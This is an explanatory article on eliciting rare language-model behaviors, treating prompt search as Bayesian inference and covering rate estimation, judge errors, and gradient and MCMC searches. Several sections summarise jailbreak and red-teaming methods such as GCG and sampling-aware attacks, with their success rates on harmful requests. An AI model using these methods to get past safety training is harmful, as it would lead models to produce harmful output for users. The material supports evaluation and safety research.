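# Searching for inputs that produce a target behavior, treated as an inference problem

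## What it means to infer an input from a behavior

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and writes a response one word fragment (a token) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Evaluators usually write prompts and read the responses, but sometimes they start with a behavior, such as a false claim to have a human body or an irrelevant mention of a goblin in a book review, and look for prompts, conversations or software environments that would bring it out. The model under study is the target model, the behavior is the target behavior, and an input that produces it with substantial probability is a triggering input.

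In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025), Li, Chowdhury and colleagues call running a prompt the forward problem and finding a prompt for a given response the backward problem. The forward problem takes one run of the model, but the backward problem has no comparable procedure, partly because there are so many candidate prompts. The small models that Wu and Hilton study in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10^46 possible ten-token prompts.

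The backward problem also has more than one right answer. As Li and colleagues point out, a model will produce the words "over the lazy dog" if the prompt asks it to repeat them, or if the prompt is the opening of the familiar sentence about the quick brown fox. A search that looks only for the prompt that makes a chosen output most probable tends to end in a useless, unintelligible string of tokens. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a badly posed problem, in which nothing favors prompts that a person might write. The paper adds a probability distribution over prompts, which turns the search into a problem of statistical inference.

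### Bayes' rule for inputs

The inference requires two things. One is the reference distribution, p(x), which gives the probability of each input x before anyone has looked at a response. It might describe a chatbot's ordinary traffic or an artificial procedure for generating text. How common a behavior is depends on which distribution is used.

The other is the elicitation probability, p(B|x), which is the probability that one sampled response to the fixed input x shows the behavior B. The term comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A judge (a rule or a model) decides whether a response shows B. Elicitation probabilities can differ greatly between innocent prompts. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 everyday prompts and searched them for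 the word "goblin". The word appeared in about 80 per 100,000 responses to a request for a scene with Godzilla, and in about 2.4 per 100,000 responses to a question about the meaning of "get sandbagged". For 12 of the 20 prompts, the rate was below 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying the two ingredients gives p(x)p(B|x), the probability that input x arrives and that the response to it shows the behavior. Adding up this product over all inputs gives the behavior probability:

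p(B) = Σ p(x) p(B|x)

This is the elicitation probability averaged over the reference distribution. It is also the long-run share of responses that would show the behavior if inputs really arrived according to p(x), and so it is the rate that an evaluator wants to know. Dividing one input's product by the total gives Bayes' rule:

p(x|B) = p(x) p(B|x) / p(B)

The left-hand side is the posterior over inputs, which is the distribution of inputs among the cases where the behavior occurred. The evaluator wants to know both this distribution and the denominator, which is the overall probability of the behavior. In many other uses of Bayes' rule, the denominator matters only as a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

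An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose the target behavior is mentioning a goblin when the user has not, and prompts come in three kinds. Kind A asks for a dungeon in one obscure game. It makes up one in a million prompts, and 90% of the responses to it mention a goblin. Kind B asks for a bedtime story. It makes up one in a thousand prompts, and 1% of the responses mention a goblin. Kind C is every other prompt, and one in a million of the responses mentions a goblin.

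| Kind of prompt | Share of traffic | Elicitation probability | Product | Share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dungeon requests | 0.000001 | 0.9 | 0.0000009 | 8% |
| B: bedtime stories | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 84% |
| C: everything else | 0.998999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 8% |
| All prompts | 1 | | 0.0000119 | 100% |

The behavior probability is about 1.19 in 100,000. Most goblins come from bedtime stories, although a bedtime story hardly ever contains one.

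### Three goals that call for different computations

To find one triggering input, an evaluator searches for the x that maximizes p(B|x). In the example, the search returns a dungeon request. This shows that the model can produce the behavior and gives developers a case to reproduce and fix. It does not reveal that bedtime-story requests can also trigger the behavior. If the developers fixed kind A completely, the probability of the behavior would fall from 1.19 to 1.10 in 100,000.

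The maximum still matters because traffic changes. If someone posted the dungeon request online and its share rose a thousandfold, to one prompt in a thousand, the probability of the behavior would rise to about 91 in 100,000, roughly 77 times its old value. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about very rare inputs, since a shift in the distribution can make them much more likely, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

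Covering the different kinds of input that trigger a behavior means sampling from the posterior, p(x|B). A hundred independent draws would contain about 84 bedtime stories and 8 prompts of each other kind. Each kind appears in proportion to how much of the behavior it accounts for, which is useful for deciding what to repair first but less useful for finding every kind. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the posterior would be missing from a hundred draws about 90% of the time. Because the posterior is hard to sample directly, some researchers train a second model, called an investigator, to write prompts that trigger the behavior.

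Estimating the rate means computing p(B), and neither a triggering input nor a set of posterior samples is enough for that. If all three elicitation probabilities in the example were ten times smaller, the behavior would occur a tenth as often, but the posterior would still be 8%, 84% and 8%. An evaluator could not tell the two models apart from posterior samples alone, even with a thousand perfect ones.

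Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars in simulation made similar distinctions earlier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system fail, from estimating the probability of failure. Between these it places the task of finding the most likely failure, which is the disturbance with the highest p(x) among those that cause one. This task has no exact counterpart above. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) infers the whole distribution over failures, which corresponds to covering the kinds. It tests the method on a pendulum controller, a driving scenario and a lunar lander.

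For language models, the most likely failure can be a poor summary of the posterior, even though it takes p(x) into account. It is a single input, and a kind of prompt can hold most of the posterior without containing the most probable input. Suppose kind A, the dungeon request, is one exact wording, and kind B, the bedtime stories, is a million different wordings, each with a billionth of the traffic. The most probable single input is then the dungeon request, with 8% of the posterior. Each bedtime story has less than a thousandth of a percent, but together they account for 84%.

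### Chance in the input and chance in the response

The behavior probability combines two sources of randomness, the choice of input and the model's sampling of a response. Studies of rare behavior often hold one of them fixed, so their figures measure different things depending on which one they fix.

Wu and Hilton's models always output the most probable next token, so the elicitation probability of each input is either 0 or 1. The behavior probability is then the share of inputs that trigger the behavior.

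Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do the reverse by fixing a query and estimating the probability that a response to it is harmful. To show why one response per query is too few, they put 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, to five models with safety training. When each model gave one response, taking the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. But over 10,000 random responses per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 63.9%.

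The 74.0% is a share of requests, though, not of responses. If every request had an elicitation probability of only 1.35 in 10,000, about 74% of them would yield at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries. The two measurements also used different rules for choosing tokens, and an elicitation probability depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

Jones and colleagues also use "behavior frequency", which is easy to confuse with the behavior probability. It is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the goblin example, only dungeon requests count at a threshold of 0.5, and the behavior frequency is one in a million. At a threshold of 0.005, the bedtime stories count too, and the frequency rises to about one in a thousand. The behavior probability lies between these two values and doesn't depend on a threshold.

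The distinction affects how an evaluator should use a fixed number of runs. To estimate p(B) alone, the evaluator should use a new prompt for each run, because a second response to the same prompt gives no information about other prompts. To learn which prompts produce the behavior, the evaluator has to run the same prompt many times.

### Plain Monte Carlo and rare behaviors

The simplest way to estimate the behavior probability p(B) is plain Monte Carlo. The evaluator draws n inputs from the reference distribution, runs the target model once on each, has the judge mark which responses show the behavior, and divides the number of marked responses by n. The expected value of this estimate is p(B). The inputs that produced the marked responses are also exact samples from the posterior, so in principle this procedure serves all three goals.

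This method takes too many runs to be practical. Each hit takes 1/p(B) runs on average, which is about 84,000 in the goblin example. A hit from a dungeon request takes about 1.1 million. The typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is roughly 1/√(n·p(B)), where n·p(B) is the expected number of hits. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, or about 8.4 million runs in the goblin example.

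Smaller tests give misleading estimates. If a behavior occurs in 1 of every 100,000 samples, a test with 1,000 samples finds no instances 99% of the time, so the estimate is zero. The remaining 1% of tests usually find one instance, which gives an estimate of 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but no single test of that size can produce it. A count of zero also doesn't show how rare the behavior is, since, as Wu and Hilton note, it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

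Researchers use brute-force sampling when they need a trustworthy figure to compare other methods with, but they keep the models small. Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses per prompt so that a behavior with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear about 500 times, which brings the relative error below 5%. They used 20 prompts, for a total of a billion responses, each limited to 50 tokens, from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through transformers of one, two and four layers to measure probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Their estimates near 10^-9 are still rough, since an event that rare would appear only about four times. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) work in the same range and call plain sampling infeasible there. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted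 Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, address the same inefficiency by moving the sampling budget toward partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event.

Rates this low matter because people use the models far more than a few thousand times. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports that its audience has since grown to 1.2 billion active users. If the goblin example described the mid-2025 traffic, the model would bring up goblins about 30,000 times a day, about 25,000 of them in bedtime stories. Goblins are harmless, but a seriously harmful behavior at the same rate would occur just as often.

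Angell and colleagues consider a smaller case, with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each. That averages one harmful response a day, and the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%. Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, so they use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the behavior of a large deployment. A test of 1,000 prompts is 2.5 million times smaller than one day of the mid-2025 traffic.

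## Specifying the inputs, the behavior and the judge

The goblin example assumed known shares of traffic, a clear rule for what counts as a mention, and a judge that makes no mistakes. A real evaluator has to settle all three in writing before the search starts, because changing any of them changes the answer. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) wrote a grading prompt for each kind of misbehavior and kept it fixed so that they could compare rates before and after a model's release. The written specification should also include the target model's version and sampling settings.

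### Where the inputs come from

For later calculations, being able to compute p(x) for a given input matters more than how natural the reference distribution's inputs look. Reweighting methods draw inputs from a proposal distribution that produces the behavior more often than the reference distribution does. They then multiply each result by an importance weight, which is the input's probability under the reference distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the inputs, compares p(x) at the current input with p(x) at the next candidate. Both methods fail if the evaluator can draw inputs from the reference distribution but can't compute a particular input's probability.

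| Reference distribution | Can the evaluator compute p(x)? | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random tokens | Yes | Nothing, but the text is unnatural |
| Prompts written by a language model | Yes, if the model writes them in one pass and reveals its token probabilities | Otherwise, reweighting and MCMC over prompts |
| Prompts induced by a surrogate model | Not easily for a prompt, but yes for the random vector behind it | Reweighting prompts that come from another source |
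| Public chat logs | No, only sample | Reweighting newly written prompts, and MCMC |
| Production traffic | No; the developer can sample, and outsiders can do neither | The same, and for outsiders plain Monte Carlo too |

Wu and Hilton use eight distributions of the first type. One produces strings of random hexadecimal characters, and another produces series of unrelated English words. Because a program draws each token independently, p(x) is the product of the token probabilities. People don't write to chatbots this way, so the rates measured on these inputs are mainly useful for testing estimation methods.

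A language model writes more natural prompts, and p(x) is still a product, now of each token's probability given the tokens before it. But a company that sells access to a model may not reveal those probabilities. The product also no longer gives p(x) if the model drafts, revises and filters its prompts, as a scenario generator might. Many drafts can lead to the same final prompt, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

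RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoids this problem by drawing a random vector from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A fixed formula turns the vector into a series of points in the space where a second model, the surrogate, represents its tokens. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives the prompt. Computing a prompt's probability would require summing over all the vectors that lead to it, but the probability density of a single vector has a simple formula, so a random walk can move through the vectors instead of the prompts. A different surrogate gives a different distribution of prompts, and so a different answer. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as controlled comparisons, not as estimates of how often users would see the behavior.

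Chat logs are closer to real use. WildChat, a public collection, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 of these conversations. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. A behavior must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size. The age and simplicity of the conversations also matter. When Sheahan and Carroll used them to predict rates in OpenAI's own traffic, the errors were about 37 times larger for misbehavior connected with tool use and long tasks than for other kinds.

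A log doesn't provide a probability for a new prompt generated by a search. An evaluator can run the more suspicious logged conversations more often and correct for the extra sampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest for future work, but this only covers inputs already in the log. An evaluator can also train a language model on the log and use its probabilities as p(x). This makes reweighting possible, but the result describes the trained model's imitation of the traffic.

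Production traffic fits the question best, but only the developer has it, and even the developer may not use all of it. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, enterprise accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with file attachments. A fixed list of test questions can't replace production traffic, because it doesn't specify how often people use each wording, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

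### Ordinary users and attackers

An evaluator worried about attacks may want to include them in the distribution, but the result is then no longer the rate among ordinary users. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 of every 100,000 responses to ordinary prompts and in 10% of responses to attacks. If attacks make up 1% of the distribution, the behavior probability is about 101 in 100,000. If they make up 0.1%, it is about 11 in 100,000. Attacks account for most of both figures, so each figure mainly reflects the share of attacks the evaluator chose. The real share is hard to know in advance, and attackers can change it at any time, so it is better to report the rates for ordinary prompts and attacks separately.

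Failure rates can be much higher on prompts chosen to be difficult than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI keeps a set of challenging prompts, taken from real traffic because they had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of these prompts, compared with 39 per 100,000 responses in sampled ChatGPT traffic, a rate about 146 times lower. The ratio was about 60 for sexual content and about 1,200 for graphic violence, so no fixed factor converts one rate into the other. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, help with violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the challenging prompts but fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 responses in traffic.

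### What counts as the behavior

The strictest way to define a behavior is as an exact string. If the string is "over the lazy dog", multiplying the target model's token probabilities gives the elicitation probability in a single run, without sampling or a judge. Wu and Hilton use the shortest possible string, a single token, and check whether the model ranks it first as the next token. Exact strings leave no room for grading errors, but they miss paraphrases of behaviors that a model can word in many ways, such as claiming to have a human body.

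A rubric, a written description of the behavior that a second model applies, covers the paraphrases. One rubric in Williams and colleagues covers claims to first-hand experiences, possessions or contacts in the physical world. With a rubric, the elicitation probability has no formula, so the evaluator has to sample responses and grade them. The rubric's wording also affects the measured rate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges that look for harmful responses, human labelers counted a response as harmful if it tried to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A rubric that required working instructions would give a lower rate.

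The fourth option is a severity score with a threshold. Angell and colleagues use a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they count a response as harmful if it scores 0.75 or above. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 could only raise their estimates. Eshra and colleagues measure a response's length or repetitiveness, without a model judge. For repetitiveness, they compute the share of distinct sequences of two, three and four items, multiply the three shares and subtract the product from 1. A response in which half the sequences of each length are distinct scores 0.875.

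Methods that approach a rare behavior in stages need a graded score. Suppose one prompt in a million produces a response longer than 8,000 tokens. The evaluator first finds the length that one response in ten exceeds, then generates more prompts whose responses exceed it, finds the length that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on. Six steps reach one in a million. With a yes-or-no score, nearly every response in the first batch gets a "no", and the evaluator can't tell which ones came closest. A coarse scale may not help either, because if 99.99% of responses get the lowest score, reaching the second-lowest is already a rare event.

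### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 responses show the behavior, and that the judge flags 90% of those (its recall) and 0.1% of the rest (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior present | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Behavior absent | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,009 | 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

With a false positive rate of 0.001 and a true rate of 0.00001, fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, and the share of flagged responses is about 100 times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) approximates the relative error for a rare behavior as the false positive rate divided by the true rate, which is 100 here. Missed cases distort the estimate far less, since at worst they reduce it to zero. The problem also affects much more common behaviors. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which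 tests judges on hidden intentions in model responses, the share of correct flags collapses when 5% of responses show the behavior, which is 5,000 times the rate here.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of audio models, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that humans considered safe, or 13.7%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. At that false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 137,000 responses in the example. Other judges are more likely to miss bad responses. On the human-rights questions of *UDHRBench* (2026), the judge Fanar, with no worked examples in its prompt, missed violations 14 to 20 times as often as it raised false alarms. Another judge's safety filter blocked it from grading many of the worst responses.

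Judges do worse on harder cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 responses that one judge had flagged as harmful, and humans judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges then graded a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Because one judge had already flagged every response, these figures apply to an evaluator who wants a second judge to check the first one's flags, but they don't give an error rate for all traffic.

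If the evaluator knows the recall r and the false positive rate f, simple algebra removes the bias. The expected share of flagged responses is r·p(B) + f·(1 − p(B)), so

p(B) = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

In the example, the formula gives (0.00100899 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001) = 0.00001, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval.

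For rare behaviors, the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in f makes the result badly wrong. If the evaluator estimated f at 0.09%, the corrected rate would be 121 per million instead of 10. At 0.11%, it would be negative. Estimating f well enough to get p(B) within roughly 10% would take about a billion human-labeled responses. Even if f were known exactly, this test would be unreliable, because the number of false alarms in a million responses typically varies by about 32 from one sample to the next, and there are only 10 true cases. In the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, uncertainty about recall contributes almost nothing at low rates, but uncertainty about f counts in full.

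When the judge is weak, r − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured r − f for a judge that marked answers to biology questions, and found it was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Error rates measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another, and Fiedler found a case in which reusing them produced a confident ranking with the worse model first.

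The formula doesn't help when there are no flags, because it then returns zero or a negative number regardless of recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge had often detected such defects, but nobody had connected its scores to the check, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed rules. Running some known failures through the whole system would have revealed the missing connection.

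### What human review repairs

Reading all 1,009 flagged responses would remove the false alarms and leave 9 true cases, which gives an estimate of 9 per million. This improves the estimate greatly and is far more practical than the formula. But it doesn't recover the true case the judge missed, and reviewers can't tell from the flagged responses that one is missing. If the judge's recall were 45%, reviewers would find only 4 or 5 of the 10 true cases and have no sign that the judge had missed the rest.

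*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) discusses an audit of this kind, in which researchers drew 1,000 job advertisements and read the 26 that a classifier had labeled as remote work. Nine of the labels were wrong, but the researchers didn't read the other 974 advertisements, so they couldn't measure how many remote jobs the classifier had missed. On LinkedIn postings, the same classifier missed half of the jobs employers had listed as remote, partly because it used a different definition of remote work.

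Reading a sample of unflagged items helps estimate the share of true cases a classifier misses, as long as the evaluator divides by the total number of true cases. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), annotators checked whether posts by AI agents disclosed information about the agents' owners. They confirmed 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 missed disclosures among 361 unflagged ones (1.7%). The paper calls this 1.7% a false negative rate, but it is a share of unflagged posts, not of true disclosures. These figures would imply a recall of about 84% if the classifier flagged 1,000 of 10,000 posts, but about 32% if it flagged only 100.

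When a behavior occurs once in 100,000 responses, reading random unflagged responses to find cases the judge missed is impractical. In the example, there is only one missed case among 998,991 unflagged responses. The evaluator can instead test the judge on known cases of the behavior, but the measured recall then applies only to cases that resemble them.

### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

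A false positive rate is an average, and the errors may be concentrated in a few kinds of input. Suppose the goblin judge wrongly flags every response about cooking a turkey, perhaps because of the word "gobbler", and one prompt in a thousand asks for a turkey recipe. The judge's false positive rate is then only about 0.1%. But a search for the prompt with the highest rate of flags will return a request for a turkey recipe, which is flagged every time, over the dungeon request, which leads to a goblin only 90% of the time. Sampling from the posterior doesn't avoid the problem, because if the judge makes no other mistakes, about 99% of the samples will be requests for turkey recipes.

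This also invalidates the correction formula. Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the behavior becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A search guided by the judge changes those rates because it favors inputs on which the judge is wrong.

The judge's random errors are enough to mislead a search that makes many attempts. If a model never shows the behavior and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its responses, the chance of at least one flag in 10,000 attempts is 99.995%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and counts a single flag as a success. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate of those tested, but the lowest after correcting for the share of false flags. For several methods, human ratings of harmfulness did not consistently rise as the search progressed.

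The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This works if the judge errs at random, since a person can then check whether any of them shows the behavior. It doesn't help with the turkey recipes, where the judge makes the same mistake every time. A second judge not used in the search might catch that mistake, but for some behaviors the paper found that nearly all the judges agreed on labels that differed from the human ones, so someone still has to read the responses for any input a search returns.

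## Optimizing for one triggering input and sampling many with Markov chains

With the reference distribution, the behavior and the judge settled, the evaluator needs a score s(x) that tends to be higher for inputs that are more likely to trigger the behavior. An optimizer looks for the input with the highest score. A Markov chain moves from input to input and spends more time on those with high scores. One formula covers both:

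q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(s(x)/T)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and T is a positive number called the temperature. Wu and Hilton note that q best balances a high average score against closeness to the reference distribution p(x). A lower temperature puts more weight on the score.

Suppose the score is the logarithm of the elicitation probability. At T = 1, exp(s(x)) equals p(B|x), so q is the posterior. Other temperatures give the three kinds of prompt in the goblin example these shares:

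| Temperature | A: dungeon requests | B: bedtime stories | C: everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 (posterior) | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.0001% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As T falls toward zero, q concentrates on the inputs with the highest score, however rare they are, and sampling turns into optimization. The reference distribution then only excludes impossible inputs and breaks ties. To find the most likely failure, an evaluator has to apply the temperature to the whole product p(x)p(B|x), so that p(x) still affects the result as T falls.

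This score is hard to use with a rubric, because it has to be estimated from sampled responses. If 20 responses per input show no instance of the behavior for nearly every input, nearly all inputs get the same score, which can't guide the search. Many searches therefore use a substitute score. Wu and Hilton use the target token's logit, the number from which the model computes that token's probability. T = 1 has no special meaning for a logit, so they tuned the temperature on more common tokens and chose values between 0.67 and 3.34 for their Markov chains.

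### Ranking replacements with gradients

An optimizer that adjusts continuous values can take a small step in the direction that raises the score, but a token can only be replaced or left alone. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, a ten-token prompt has 482,610 possible one-token replacements, and testing each one would take a separate run of the model.

Gradients can be used to estimate how each replacement would change the score without running the model on each one. Each token enters the model as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the token's own entry is 1 and the others are 0. The score can also be computed for fractional entries, such as 0.9 for "castle" and 0.1 for "cave", although no text corresponds to them. It therefore has a gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change as each entry increases slightly. If the rate is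 2.0 for "cave" and 0.5 for the current token, "castle", the estimated gain from replacing "castle" with "cave" is 1.5. One forward and one backward pass through the model give such an estimate for all 482,610 replacements.

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate throughout the replacement, which is often wrong. Optimizers therefore use the ranking to shortlist prompts, run the model on those, and keep the one with the best actual score. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used method from 2023, works this way.

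*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea in ARCA, which searches over prompts and outputs together. This helps when the evaluator can describe the output but doesn't know its wording, as in a search for French prompts that the model continues in English. ARCA changes one token at a time, in the prompt or the output, to try to increase both how well the pair fits the description and how probable the output is given the prompt. The search succeeds when the pair fits well enough and the model continues the prompt with exactly that output when it always chooses its most probable token.

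When the search covers the output, the gradient at an output token reflects the token's effect on later tokens but not how probable the token is after the earlier ones, so the gradient at the last token is zero. ARCA computes the missing part exactly in one forward pass and estimates the rest by averaging gradients at several random tokens. In the French-to-English search, ARCA found prompts such as "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor", while an earlier method, AutoPrompt, found none.

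ARCA can also search for a prompt that leads to a fixed output. When the outputs were the names of the 100 US senators, it succeeded in 72% of runs on GPT-2, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some of the prompts revealed outdated facts in GPT-2. For example, it completed a prompt about Florida's governor with "Rick Scott", who was a senator by then.

Later optimizers do better on the related, harder task of recovering the exact prompt behind an output. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces SODA, which uses gradients to adjust a mixture of tokens at each position and periodically restarts from a random point. Given the logits of every possible next token from a model with 33 million parameters, SODA recovered 79.5% of random prompts of one to ten tokens, compared with 11.8% for GCG and 10.1% for ARCA. Its success rate fell from 100% for three-token prompts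 to 13.6% for ten-token prompts. Given only 25 tokens of output text, SODA recovered 3.6% and ARCA 1.6%. Different prompts can produce the same text, so a search can fail at this task and still find a triggering input.

Other methods pass the gradient through the judge as well. Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024), in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, searched for six-token prompts whose responses a classifier rated unsafe. The success rate was 71% according to that classifier, but only 33% according to a larger, independent one. Part of the problem was that the first classifier also took the prompt as input, which could lead it to flag a harmless response. With an added term that favored realistic prompts, the figures rose to 94% and 86%.

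### Why optimized prompts are often gibberish

Optimized prompts tend to be gibberish when the objective leaves out p(x). Nando Tezoh and colleagues searched for questions that would make a small Llama model give a chosen answer. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the racing driver, GCG returned a string that included "Plantae.VERSION roli Batman". Their Markov chain returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". Across 371 questions, GCG's prompts often made the answer more probable than the original human question did, but they had almost no probability as text.

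Suppose each token of a natural ten-token question has a probability of about 1 in 50 given the tokens before it, and each token of a ten-token gibberish string has a probability of one in a million. The question's reference probability is about 10^-17 and the string's is 10^-60. Even if the string always triggers the behavior and the question does so only 1% of the time, the question's posterior probability is still about 10^41 times the string's. The string shows what the model can do, and an attacker could send it on purpose, but it accounts for almost none of the behavior in ordinary use.

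Adding log p(x) to the objective should help, but it may not be enough. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also ran GCG with this term, and its prompts were still mostly gibberish when the search started from random tokens. The prompts were much more natural when it started from a question written by a reverse model, trained to generate questions from answers. The Markov chain always started from such a question. An automated judge preferred its prompts for 329 of the 371 questions, but the competing methods all started from random tokens. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the starting point rather than the sampling.

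### What a failed search shows

If an optimizer finds nothing, there may be no triggering input, or the search may have missed one. ARCA's results suggest that misses are common. In one test, three optimizers searched for prompts that would make GPT-2 produce specific comments of up to three tokens. For some of the three-token comments, at least one run of any optimizer succeeded, and on those comments ARCA succeeded in only 58% of its runs on average. The true miss rate could be higher than 42%, because this figure leaves out any reachable comments that every run missed.

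An evaluator can measure a search method's miss rate by searching for inputs that are known to exist. Skapars and colleagues found 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps. They argue that a failed search of this length gives 90% confidence that no four-token input produces the output, but this doesn't follow, because the confidence also depends on how likely such an input was beforehand. A failed search would lower a 50% chance to 9%, but a 99% chance only to 91%. The 90% success rate also applies only to inputs like the random ones in the test.

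### Better prompts or more responses

A search for a single instance of the behavior can use its computation to improve the prompt or to sample more responses to the same prompt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested five attack methods in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that one optimization step took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 responses of 256 tokens each, depending on the method. For GCG, a step was equivalent to 92 responses. If 1% of the responses to a prompt show the behavior, 200 responses have an 87% chance of including at least one instance, and generating them takes about as much computation as two GCG steps.

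Beyer and colleagues tested the methods with 100 harmful requests on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The usual procedure uses almost all its computation on optimization and then generates one response. The most efficient way to match its results was to optimize less and sample 100 to 200 responses, which cut the computation by up to a factor of 100. With equal computation, extra sampling raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points.

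Sampling more responses per request also changed which model seemed safer. After 250 steps of GCG, one response per request gave a success rate of 20% on Gemma 3 1B and 37% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, the rates were 87% and 79%. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, a method called PAIR consistently improved the prompts during a search. GCG mainly made refusals less common and hardly increased the harmfulness of the other responses.

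How to divide the budget depends on what the evaluator wants to find. If one response in 200 shows the behavior, the model can produce it, but the prompt isn't a triggering input in the sense used here because its elicitation probability is low. Extra responses also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm.

### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

Repeated optimization can find several triggering inputs, but it doesn't control how often each kind appears. MCMC is designed to sample inputs in proportion to q(x). When the chain is at input x, it generates a candidate x′ with probability m(x′|x), then either moves to x′ or stays at x. Statisticians call m a proposal distribution, but unlike the one used for reweighting, it depends on the current input. The evaluator can choose any m that lets the chain eventually reach every input with positive probability under q. The evaluator must then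 choose the acceptance probability, a.

Suppose the chain already visits inputs in proportion to q. The proportions stay the same if, for every pair of inputs, the chain moves from x to x′ as often as it moves back:

q(x) m(x′|x) a(x→x′) = q(x′) m(x|x′) a(x′→x)

The forward acceptance probability divided by the backward one must therefore equal

R = q(x′) m(x|x′) / [q(x) m(x′|x)]

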